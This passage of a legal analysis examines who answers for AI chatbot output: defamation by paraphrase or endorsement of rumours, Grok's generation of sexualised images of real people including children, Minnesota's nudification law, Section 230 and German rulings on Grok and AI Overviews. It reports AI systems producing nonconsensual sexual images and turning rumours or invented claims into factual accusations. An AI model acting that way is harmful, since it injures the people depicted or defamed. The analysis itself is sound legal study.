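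Starbuck's notices to Google were important because they could be evidence that people there knew what its system was likely to say. He had complained publicly in December 2023 about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and a Google employee wrote to him the same day. In February 2024, she told him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google combined Bard with its newer Gemini that month. Starbuck wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements in his suit dates from 14 August. Adams had not seen the letters, but reasoned that they might have identified the same false statements and that the responsible employees might have done nothing, which Starbuck would still have to prove.

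Without a notice, an echo is a weaker case for actual malice than an invention. According to Adams, courts may infer malice from evidence that:

- the defendant made the story up;
- the story was so improbable that only a reckless person would have spread it;
- the defendant had a motive to harm the plaintiff;
- the defendant knew of or suspected an error and refused to acknowledge it.

An accurate quotation of Ana's review is not a fabrication, and the claim that a dentist reuses needles would not by itself alert the company to a problem. If the company refuses to act after a complaint, that could count against it whether the chatbot invented the accusation or repeated it.

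If Ana made the rumour up, she knew it was false, and that would help Dr. Reed prove fault in a claim against her. But she does not work for the company, so a court would have no obvious reason to treat her knowledge as the company's.

The company's knowledge is also hard to prove when the system changes the user's words. The journalist in *Masson* had allegedly altered quotations deliberately, but when a model drops "I heard", no one at the company has decided to alter that sentence. The evidence would be stronger if the company had told the model to remove hedges from every review, because an identifiable person would have made that decision. Internal tests showing that the model often restated rumours as facts would also help, but they would not show that anyone knew about Dr. Reed.

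Dr. Reed is probably a private figure and would ordinarily need to prove only negligence, which does not require that anyone at the company knew about the answer. *Walters* suggests that Dr. Reed would still need an expert to explain what a reasonable AI company would have done. The expert could cite the research in which a short warning made models less likely to elaborate on false medical details. That research did not cover hedges in reviews, so the expert would have to test whether a similar instruction would have kept Ana's "I heard" in the answer.

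## Who answers for what Grok makes at a user's request?

No court appears to have decided whether the user, the company or both must answer for an image that Grok makes at a user's request. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. On X, xAI hosts the original photograph, runs the model that alters it and publishes the result, so it can't blame a separate toolmaker or website, only the users who made the requests.

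### How users had Grok alter photographs

xAI added Grok to X in December 2024, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* (2026). Paying subscribers could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit a picture, and Grok would publish the edited version as a reply. In December 2025, xAI opened image generation to everyone on X. Over the next few weeks, users had Grok turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images without their consent. xAI restricted the feature on 8 January 2026.

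The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in that period, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes what seems to be the same estimate, as given to Minnesota legislators. It covers 11 days and works out at 190 sexualised images a minute, or about 65% of all the pictures Grok made. A sexualised image is not necessarily unlawful, so the total does not show how many people could sue.

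These pictures only partly repeat material from other people. The face comes from a photograph somebody posted and the idea comes from the user's request, but the model generates the body. The person who posted the photograph is often the victim, whereas in the dentist example Ana supplies the words and Dr. Reed is harmed.

Suppose Ana hears a rumour that Dr. Reed took a used needle out of a bin. She uploads a photograph of Dr. Reed and asks the system for a version that shows this. Ana supplied both the face and the accusation, but the system produced what looks like photographic proof.

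### Suits that treat the images as xAI's own

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. She alleges that Grok altered real photographs of her, some from her childhood, into sexual images that circulated on X. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she also says that xAI failed to remove the images after she asked publicly and privately.

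She argues in her complaint that Section 230 does not protect xAI because what Grok generates and publishes is the company's own creation. She also claims that Grok is unreasonably dangerous as designed. This gives her a second argument against Section 230 protection, since the design claim concerns how xAI built Grok as well as what Grok published.

The courts have so far dealt mainly with where the case should be heard. xAI moved it to federal court, where a judge refused St. Clair immediate relief but ordered the company to explain why the relief should not be granted. The judge also asked why the case should not go to Texas. xAI sued St. Clair there, alleging that she had breached its terms of service by suing in New York. She called that suit "jurisdictional bullying" and asked the Texas court to dismiss it, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026).

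In July, the New York judge refused to delay the transfer while St. Clair asked an appeals court to stop it, as Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports.

Four people, using pseudonyms, have brought a proposed class action against xAI in San José, California. Three of them use X. One, a woman, posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had used it to generate a new image and posted the result publicly. Another says Grok published at least six altered images of her within two days. The third, a man, found two altered images of himself. All three reported the images to X.

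The fourth plaintiff alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from photographs of her as a child. Nobody shared those images on X. Her claim therefore tests whether xAI is responsible for generating an image and delivering it privately to one user.

xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause this case during related criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas. Pitts refused both requests on 28 September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Pitts had earlier let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms.

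Other plaintiffs have filed similar suits. Five children brought a separate class action in California, two families sued in Arkansas, and a British member of parliament sued in London.

### xAI's suit against a user

In July 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man who faces criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he used Grok to turn non-sexual photographs into sexually explicit ones without the consent of the people in them. According to The Next Web, this appears to be the first case an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. Harwood had not publicly responded when the article appeared.

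xAI's legal claim is that Harwood broke his contract with the company. Its terms forbid users to undress real people or sexualise children. The terms also contain an indemnity clause, under which a user must cover certain costs that the company incurs because of that user. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that xAI wants Harwood to pay for lawsuits that his alleged victims bring against it.

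xAI could win this case without proving that Harwood alone made the images. An indemnity divides the bill between the company and the user, but it does not stop a victim from suing the company. It is also worth little if the user has no money.

xAI must also show that Harwood agreed to the terms. In a separate privacy suit in August, another San José judge held that Grok's sign-up page and chat screen had not given a user clear enough notice to form a contract, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026). That ruling does not bind the Texas court, and Harwood may have seen different screens.

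In its complaint, xAI says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. These numbers support xAI's claim that it enforces its rules. They also show that xAI knew about large-scale misuse, which could hurt its defence if a court asks whether it took reasonable care.

| Case | Who made the images, according to the party suing | State of the case |
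|---|---|---|
| St. Clair's suit | xAI | In July, a New York judge refused to delay its transfer to Texas |
| San José class action | xAI | Continuing in California after the judge refused a pause and a transfer |
| xAI v. Harwood | The user | Filed in Texas in July, with no reported decision on the claim |

### How Section 230 might apply to the images

None of the reported rulings in the three cases interprets Section 230. If xAI relies on the statute, it will have to persuade a court that somebody else provided the images.

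xAI would argue that the user chose the photograph and described the change, while Grok processed the request like any other. In its Minnesota court filings, xAI says people also use the tool to make colouring pages and restore family photographs. Such a tool resembles the neutral tools that *Roommates.com* protects.

*Bouck v. Meta* is the closest authority against xAI. Judge Seeborg held that advertising copy written by Meta's software was Meta's creation, even though scammers had supplied the idea. xAI could distinguish the case because Meta's software wrote some lines that went beyond what the advertiser had asked for, while many Grok users asked for exactly the feature that made the picture harmful.

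That distinction is good evidence against the user, but it doesn't clear xAI, because both can be providers of the same image. By the reasoning in *Accusearch*, where a court held a website responsible for telephone records it had commissioned, a user who orders a sexual image of a stranger helps to develop it. But xAI's software generates the realistic body, which is not in the photograph and which most users could not draw themselves.

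In *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (2026), the legal scholar Joshua Villanueva explains that X's Section 230 argument is strongest when a user makes a picture with an outside tool and then posts it, because someone else created the picture, even if X handled the post badly. With Grok, a court can accept that X only hosted the original photograph and still find that xAI created the altered one.

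The victims' complaints to X matter only if the statute does not apply. Under *Zeran*, a host keeps its immunity even after it receives a complaint. But if xAI is itself a provider of the image, its failure to act on them could help prove fault.

### Minnesota's law on election deepfakes

In April 2025, X asked a federal judge to strike down a Minnesota law that bans using deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made pictures, videos or recordings, to influence elections. X argued that the law violated the right to free speech, was too vague and conflicted with Section 230, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025).

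X's Section 230 argument there depends on its role as a host. If a campaign volunteer makes a fake video of a candidate with another company's software and posts it on X, the volunteer provided the video. A ruling for X on this point would not cover a video that Grok generated.

*xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the election law had survived X's challenge as of July 2026.

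### Minnesota's law on nudification

Minnesota's second law applies to the company behind the tool, no matter who wrote the prompt. Legislators voted 197 to 1 for it, and Governor Tim Walz signed it in May 2026. It took effect on 1 August.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to the person depicted.

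Anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app or other service must not:

- allow a user to nudify an image with it;
- nudify an image on a user's behalf.

The first rule treats the user as the maker of the image, and the second treats the company as the maker. Because the law forbids both kinds of conduct, a court can find a violation without deciding whether the user or the company made the image.

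The law exempts tools that require a user's own technical skill, which it defines as a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment by a human who directs the output. Spending hours altering a photograph in ordinary editing software would probably meet this definition, but typing one sentence would not. The company's duty therefore depends on how much of the work the tool does.

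A victim can recover up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages. The state can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

Levy and Ortutay explain that most other deepfake laws penalise the people who make or share the images. Texas also makes websites and apps liable, but only if the owner either knew that the person shown had not consented or failed to remove the image promptly after a complaint. That resembles the distributor standard for bookshops. Minnesota's prohibition has no such condition. xAI objects that a company can break the law despite a good-faith effort to prevent these images, and that the law applies even when the person shown has consented.

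Minnesota cannot settle who provided an image under federal law, because its own law expressly leaves Section 230 unchanged and Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws. A company that Minnesota sues could still argue that the user provided the image. The state could answer that it is punishing the company for what its tool does, not treating it as the publisher of someone else's information.

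Minnesota's lawyers may have made that reply harder. To defeat xAI's free-speech claim, they argued that "facilitating content generation by users is all that Grok Imagine does", referring to Grok's image tool. In support, they cited *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, which gave a website Section 230 immunity. St. Clair argues instead that Grok's images are xAI's own creation. If Minnesota later seeks a penalty, xAI could quote the state's brief in its defence.

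The same brief argues that the harm happens as soon as Grok generates an image, because the person who asked for it sees it. This argument would cover the fourth San José plaintiff's situation, in which nobody posted the images on X. It also explains why Minnesota did not think removing posts after a complaint was enough.

### xAI's challenge to the nudification law

xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later. Frank (2026), in *Order*, refused on 31 July. Judge Donovan Frank reasoned that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law.

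On 4 September, Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law while the case continued. The US Justice Department had supported xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

Frank again relied on the delay. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office reported that day. xAI had already changed Grok for users in Minnesota, and Frank found that the company had not shown it was likely to soon suffer the financial losses it feared. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

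xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, blocked the law while it considers the appeal. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

The Eighth Circuit's order is hard to interpret because the court had recently been strict about such requests. In *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026), it overturned an injunction in a free-speech case because the challengers had not separately proved that they would suffer irreparable harm. Frank had refused xAI's request on similar grounds. The Eighth Circuit may have considered the harm to xAI more urgent than Frank did, or found xAI's constitutional argument strong, but it didn't say so in the order. The order does not declare the law unconstitutional.

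No later ruling in the appeal appears to have been reported by early December, so the law seems to remain on hold. No court has yet decided whether a state may place this duty on the toolmaker.

### When a user asks Grok whether a post is true

Grok also answers questions about other people's posts. A user who doubts a claim can reply "@Grok is this true?", and Grok posts an answer. That answer may repeat some of the original post and may also add something new.

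In an April 2026 analysis, Villanueva writes that X can argue it is a neutral tool for reaching other people's content if Grok only restates a question or shows what news organisations have reported. The argument is weaker when Grok gives its own verdict, because users are then relying on a sentence that the company's system generated. Villanueva compares this with the Public Data case. In that case, that company's own processing had allegedly made court records inaccurate.

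Villanueva wrote mainly about fake war videos, but the same division applies to accusations. Suppose Ana posts "I heard Dr. Reed reuses needles" on X, and Ben asks Grok whether it is true. Grok replies, "This post repeats a rumour that Dr. Reed reuses needles. Two other users have said the same. The claim appears to be accurate."

The first sentence is an echo. It keeps the accusation as a rumour and adds nothing to what Ana wrote.

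The second sentence is probably an echo too, if those two posts exist, because Grok has only counted them, as Yelp did with reviewers' scores. But if the two users were only repeating Ana's post, the sentence makes one rumour look like three independent reports, and xAI would have a weaker claim that it merely passed on what users wrote.

The third sentence is new. Ana said only that she had heard the rumour, and Ben only asked a question, so neither said the accusation was accurate.

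A one-word answer can also be a new statement. If Grok replies "Yes", it uses none of Ana's words, but readers will understand it to mean that Dr. Reed reuses needles. Ben asked Grok whether a factual claim was true, so "Yes" is itself a statement of fact. xAI might cite *Jones v. Dirty World* to argue that Grok merely endorsed Ana's accusation, but the operator in *Jones* was commenting on posts, not answering a factual question.

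"No, Ana made this up" would also be a new statement, and Ana could be the one to complain. If Grok actually ran a search, "I can't find any evidence for this" is safer because it only describes the result.

Villanueva notes that no court has set a clear rule for this situation and suggests that consumer protection law may suit it better than Section 230. The Federal Trade Commission could ask whether X misled users into trusting an unreliable fact-checker, without deciding who provided each sentence. But only the Commission could bring that case under its statute, and the case would not give Dr. Reed a defamation claim.

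Dr. Reed would probably have to sue over Grok's verdict alone, because Section 230 would protect X as the host of Ana's post and might also protect the part of Grok's reply that restates it. Everyone who reads the verdict can see Ana's accusation directly above it, so Dr. Reed would need evidence that the verdict did additional harm, such as a patient who ignored the rumour until reading Grok's verdict that it was accurate.

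## Can output be the company's speech for one purpose and not another?

The same output can be the company's speech under the First Amendment and someone else's information under Section 230. In a First Amendment case, a court asks whether the government is restricting somebody's expression, and a company can have a right to publish words that another person provided. In a Section 230 case, the court asks who provided the information.

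The two claims still sound contradictory when one company makes both. Suppose a state banned chatbots from repeating reviews of dentists. The company behind output E could challenge the ban by arguing that choosing which reviews to show Ben is its own expression. If Dr. Reed then sued over the answer, the company would argue that the words were Ana's.

### From *Moody* to *Anderson*

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. Justice Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

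Eight weeks later, the Third Circuit used this reasoning against a platform in *Anderson v. TikTok*. The court revived most of a suit over a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting the challenge. Judge Shwartz concluded that TikTok, by choosing what to recommend, "is engaged in its own first-party speech" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2024).

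The argument runs as follows:

1. A company that selects and arranges other people's words according to its own standards is expressing itself.
2. A company's own expression is first-party speech.
3. Section 230 protects a service only when someone sues it over third-party speech. The Third Circuit took this from the statute's phrase "information provided by another information content provider".
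4. Section 230 therefore does not protect the company's selection.

If this is right, the company could lose its protection for output E even when the chatbot quotes Ana exactly, because the company's system selected her review. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*, a law review article, predicts that language models will complicate the issue further. A chatbot usually writes text as well as selecting it, so its developer can claim more of the output as its own expression and can be held responsible for more of it.

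The argument may not apply to every chatbot. In *Moody*, the Court did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without applying any content standards of the platform's own. A North Carolina trial judge later reasoned that people could see TikTok's feed as reflecting each user's choices, not the company's expression. Justice Barrett also asked in *Moody* whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves the decision to an AI tool. A system that only finds the review closest to Ben's question might therefore express nothing on the company's behalf. The Third Circuit suggested that TikTok might look more like a repository of other people's videos if the girl had found the video by searching.

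### The newspaper comparison

Critics of *Anderson* reply that it uses "speech" in two senses. Words can be a company's expression because it chose to publish them, but under Section 230 they are its information only if it helped to create or develop them. A newspaper chooses to publish someone else's words whenever it prints a reader's letter. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the First Amendment protected the newspaper even though the disputed words came from an advertisement placed by supporters of the civil rights movement.

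The comparison shows that a company can have rights in someone else's words, but not that it should escape liability for them. A newspaper can still be liable for publishing a defamatory letter, and online services are treated differently only because Congress passed Section 230, partly to reverse *Stratton Oakmont*. If editorial choices like Prodigy's ended that protection, the statute would not protect a service in the situation that prompted it. Techdirt's *The Third Circuit's Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* adds that deciding to host a post is also protected expression, so by the Third Circuit's logic even hosting would lose immunity.

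A narrower version of *Anderson* is easier to defend. A recommendation can carry its own message, such as "you will like this", and a plaintiff harmed by that message would be suing over information the company provided. This argument would seldom help Dr. Reed, because the damage comes from Ana's accusation and not from the decision to show it. It might help if the chatbot introduced the review with "A reliable patient reports", since the company's system would have added the claim that Ana is reliable.

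Other courts have declined to follow *Anderson*. Quinn Emanuel cites *Patterson*, the New York decision, and *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), in which the Fourth Circuit applied Section 230 to claims about Facebook's recommendation software. The Supreme Court declined to hear *M.P.* But AEI, a Washington think tank, reports that some Ninth Circuit judges accepted the *Anderson* reasoning in *Doe v. Meta* in April 2026. According to Forster and colleagues, the approaches of Judges Berzon and Nelson would each remove immunity for conduct that courts have long protected.

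The Supreme Court does not appear to have resolved the conflict as of early December 2026, so the result may depend on where Dr. Reed sues. *Anderson* binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, while those in California follow the Ninth Circuit's rule, which is more favourable to the company.

### Who has free-speech rights in an echo?

Even if *Anderson* is wrong, somebody has to hold the free-speech right that a company relies on. In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, the law professor Jeff Kosseff names the technology company, the person who writes the prompt and the person who receives the result as possible holders. He expects courts to recognise some combination of them, but thinks clear guidance will take years.

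Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson considered the same candidates in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They were inclined to think the First Amendment protects AI output. The program has no rights, but its creators may have some, and users' rights to speak and listen are probably more important.

Ana has the strongest claim to be the speaker in output B, because she supplied the substance and is using the system to say it. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argues in its discussion of Grok that using AI does not change the constitutional analysis. On that view, Ana has the same right to write a review with a chatbot as with a pen. She has a weaker claim to be the speaker of the disciplinary record in output D, which she neither wrote nor asked for.

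xAI claimed to be the speaker, as the company that shaped the model, when it challenged a Colorado law in April 2026. The law requires developers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems. According to PPC Land, xAI argues that developing a model is an expressive act, and that its choices of training data, system prompts and safeguards are editorial judgments. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) also treats the model's answers as xAI's speech, and objects that Colorado would force the company to express the state's views.

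This argument is easier to accept for a general policy than for a single sentence. A developer that trains its model not to repeat unproven accusations has made a recognisable editorial choice, but it has not chosen to tell Ben anything about Dr. Reed. A deployer could make a similar claim about the instructions it adds in its own system prompt.

Kosseff points out that the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court relied on the rights of Americans who wanted to receive political mail from abroad, without deciding whether the foreign senders had any. Ben, as the reader, could therefore have an interest in a chatbot's answer even if no human wrote it. That interest would count against a law banning all answers about dentists, but it would not give the company a right to defame Dr. Reed.

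*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested some of these claims. A Florida mother alleged that a company's chatbot characters had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She said the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

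Conway did not hold that chatbot output can never be speech. If a later court held that, defamation law could change, because the rule in *Gertz* that a plaintiff must prove fault comes from the First Amendment. The company could no longer invoke that rule to protect its own expression, although a court might still require proof of fault to protect people like Ana and Ben.

A company could also lose on both the First Amendment and Section 230. In *Meta v. Bonta*, a challenge to a California law, Judge Davila held that the platforms' algorithms were not protected expression, a ruling now on appeal. Crowell asks whether a feature that modifies users' content might lose both protections together. That outcome is consistent with the newspaper comparison. If a company can express itself through information that someone else provided, its software can presumably also create information without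 expressing anything the company wants to say. The false record in output D might be an example.

### Whose speech does xAI say Minnesota burdens?

In *xAI v. Ellison*, its challenge to Minnesota's nudification law, xAI relies mainly on its users' speech. MPR News' *Elon Musk's company sues Minnesota over new law to bar manipulated images* (2026) reports xAI's claim that the law would abridge the rights of people who use Grok and its image tool, Grok Imagine. In the complaint, xAI says the law punishes AI platforms for "assisting in the creation of a substantial amount of protected speech". Its examples are things users make, such as satirical pictures and animated family photographs.

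A company can normally assert only its own rights. Courts make an exception when someone challenges a law as overbroad, meaning it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may legitimately ban. xAI argues that it can therefore challenge the law without showing that it is itself the speaker.

Minnesota responds first by questioning whether xAI may represent its users at all. The Attorney General's Office points out that xAI forbids users to nudify real people, suspends those who do and has sued one of them. In the state's view, this puts xAI's interests in conflict with those of the users whose conduct the law covers.

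The state also argues that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because supplying an image tool is conduct. Its brief compares the tool to computer code for 3D-printed guns and to lock picks. On this view, the law regulates what a product can do rather than what anyone says with it. The state adds that even if the law affects speech, it leaves people other ways to make the same pictures. xAI had given the example of a politician portrayed as a shirtless strongman, and the state replies that a user could make that picture in Photoshop.

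xAI has a conflict of interest with users who want sexual images of strangers. The conflict is harder to see with someone who wants the strongman picture, since both would benefit from keeping the tool available. In *Garcia*, Conway let a chatbot company assert its users' rights. Pointing users to Photoshop helps only those who can use it, although the state would reply that xAI's tool causes so much harm because it requires no skill.

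The Justice Department filed a statement of interest on 18 August. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*, the department took no side on the injunction but argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law. The federal rules cover only knowing acts, exempt matters of public concern and, for adults, apply only when the person depicted has not consented. Minnesota's law has none of these limits, and the department suggested that the law could cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. These objections concern how much speech the law restricts and do not depend on whether the speaker is xAI or its users.

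No court has decided whose speech is at stake in the Minnesota case.

xAI's position in Minnesota fits a Section 230 defence better than its position in Colorado does. If users create the images, xAI can argue that users also provide them. If Grok's answers are xAI's speech, Dr. Reed could quote the Colorado complaint in a suit over a Grok paraphrase. That would be embarrassing for xAI but should not decide the case. Courts usually hold a party to an earlier position only if it persuaded a court to accept it, and xAI could say that it chose Grok's general approach while Ana supplied the accusation.

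### Ana's right to write and the company's liability

Ana can keep her right to write with a chatbot even if the company is liable for what the chatbot adds. Suppose she asks for help with a complaint to the dental board. A law against using AI to criticise dentists would restrict her speech, whether or not anyone at the company was also speaking. But if the chatbot inserts the false disciplinary record, making the company pay damages for it does not stop her from saying anything she wanted to say.

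Broad liability could still restrict Ana indirectly, because a chatbot company that was liable without fault for every false addition might refuse to help anyone write about a named person. The Supreme Court had a similar worry about booksellers and their readers in *Smith v. California*, and Kosseff raises it about Minnesota's law.

The scope of the remedy also matters. If a court ordered the company to stop its system from producing the invented record, Ana could still use the chatbot for her complaint. An order against producing any text about Dr. Reed would prevent her, and patients with true complaints, from using it that way.

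## How do courts outside the United States attribute AI output?

Courts outside the United States attribute AI output mainly by looking at what the company's system added and how the answer appears to readers. No equivalent of Section 230 protects the company, so it relies on ordinary defamation law and narrower exemptions that often end once somebody complains. Several of the most relevant rulings come from Germany, where two courts in 2025 and 2026 ordered AI companies to stop publishing false statements that their systems had generated.

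Under the German Civil Code, a person or business can ask a court to forbid a false and damaging statement without proving that the speaker was at fault, and the speaker generally has to show that the statement is true. Such an order is easier to get than damages in an American defamation suit. German courts distinguish between someone who causes the harm directly and someone who only contributes to it. A contributor, such as a company that hosts other people's posts, usually has no duty to act until it learns of the problem.

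### The autocomplete ruling

The closest precedent for an AI system repeating a user's words is *Google “Autocomplete”* (2013), which predates generative AI. In that case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (the Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH) considered words that Google had taken from other people's searches. In May 2010, the founder of a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics found that Google's search box added "Scientology" and "fraud" to his name. He said he had no connection with either. Google's software chose such suggestions partly by counting how often other users had typed the same combination.

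An appeals court in Cologne had ruled for Google. It took the suggestions to mean only that earlier users had searched for those words together or that the words appeared on linked pages, which was true. The BGH disagreed, reasoning that people expect a search engine's suggestions to be useful and so would take "fraud" after a man's name to mean that the two were really connected. Because Google's program had made that connection by analysing the searches, the BGH treated the suggestions as Google's "own" content and refused to apply the exemption for companies that store other people's information. Austria's Supreme Court took the same view of autocomplete in OGH (2016).

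However, Google was not automatically liable. The BGH reasoned that developing the software was lawful, that damaging suggestions arise only because of what users type, and that no filter could catch every violation in advance. Google had to check a suggestion only after learning of a violation, and then had to prevent the same violation in future. The BGH sent the case back to the lower court to apply this rule.

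Under the autocomplete ruling, a company could be the speaker of a summary of Ana's review and still owe Dr. Reed nothing until Dr. Reed complained. The comparison is weaker for an exact quotation, because Ana had already made her accusation in public. The people whose searches Google counted had only typed a name and another word, which is not an accusation, so Google's software was the first to present the connection as meaningful.

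### The Hamburg order against xAI

On 6 August 2025, Grok replied to a German user on X with a list of organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. One was Campact, which heise online's *LG Hamburg* describes as a political campaign platform. According to Grok, a high proportion of Campact's money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money.

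The Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop making the claim (LG Hamburg, 2025). xAI had a chance to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true. The court did not accept that people discount a statement because an AI wrote it, since Grok describes its answers as based on facts. It held that xAI had made the statements its own by presenting them on the account it runs.

Taken literally, this reasoning covers everything posted on Grok's account, including an exact quotation of a user's post. But the court gave its reasons in a few short paragraphs, without a hearing, and did not discuss what the user had written before Grok replied. A court that knew the user had supplied the claim might say more about who made it.

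### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The Munich Regional Court explained its reasoning much more fully in LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May against Google. Two related publishers had sued over AI Overviews. When someone typed the name of their online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps, unreachable customer service and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

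The system had confused the publishers with other companies, much as it might confuse Dr. Reed with another dentist called Reed. Its main source, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they completed. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text.

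The court held that the Overview was Google's own statement. Google's AI had summarised and evaluated the search results in its own words and under its own headings, starting with a "Yes" that endorsed the accusation. Above all, the Overview contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, so Google was responsible for the result.

Both sides had cited a 2018 BGH ruling on ordinary search results, which requires a search engine to act only when a complaint points out an obvious violation. The BGH reasoned that people could hardly use the internet without search engines, and that search engine operators have no contact with the pages' authors. The Munich court held that neither reason applied to Overviews, because people can find pages through links without them, and Google can compare an Overview with its sources without contacting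 anybody. The court also distinguished the autocomplete ruling, because autocomplete suggestions are proposed questions, whereas an Overview gives an answer.

Google argued that users could see the links and check the sources. The court answered that a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. It compared users who read only the Overview with people who read only a newspaper's front page. It also noted that the text of the Overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable. Such hints had helped OpenAI win *Walters*.

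The court was also concerned that the publishers might otherwise have nobody to sue. The linked pages contained no accusations against them, and a rule limited to obvious violations would have let Google ignore any falsehood that took some work to prove.

#### Reworded customer reviews

Part of the judgment concerns claims that users really had made. Google pointed out that customers had complained online about unfulfilled subscriptions, poor service and changes of name. The court replied that reviews by unknown users did not prove the complaints were true. It added that Google could not say it had merely passed the complaints on, because it had made them its own by putting them in words the reviewers had not used.

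On this reasoning, a paraphrase of Ana's review in output E could be the company's statement even if it kept her meaning. The American material contribution test is more lenient, because it protects edits that add nothing unlawful. Dr. Reed would have an easier case over output C in Munich than in California, because the system reworded the rumour and removed "I heard". An exact quotation would be easier for the company to defend. In the Munich case, the answer that reworded the reviews also endorsed the accusation and mixed it with invented claims, so a court might be more lenient about a faithful summary that named its source.

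#### Complaints and the appeal

The Munich court did not decide whether Google had to check an Overview before anyone complained. It found that Google had received a complaint and then failed to compare the text with its sources. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that the duty to check may matter more to search companies than whose content an Overview is.

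In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the theory of liability unusual but the falsehood ordinary. The ruling is an interim order by a trial court, and Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said in June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). No appeals court appears to have ruled by early December.

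### A contrary view from Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, another regional court took a different view of the same feature. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI answers that named its brands and listed cheaper imitations. The court held that a reasonably attentive user sees an Overview as a new format for search results and does not expect the search company to write its own content. It added that the search company did not steer the answers, which depended on what other people had published.

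SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's commentary, argues that the two rulings do not necessarily conflict. The Berlin answers stayed close to the linked pages, while the Munich Overview went well beyond them. The courts also applied different laws. A trademark claim requires the defendant to have used the brand name in its own commercial communication, and a search company that lists perfumes is not selling them.

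These differences explain the results better than they explain the reasoning. The courts disagree about what ordinary users think they are reading, and neither relied on a user survey. If the Berlin court is right, Ben would read a summary of Ana's review as a report of what other people wrote. Grünecker prefers this approach because it preserves the traditional distinction between providing content and helping people find it. But the answer's wording should matter, because "One reviewer says she heard that Dr. Reed reuses needles" looks like a search result and "Yes, Dr. Reed reuses needles" does not.

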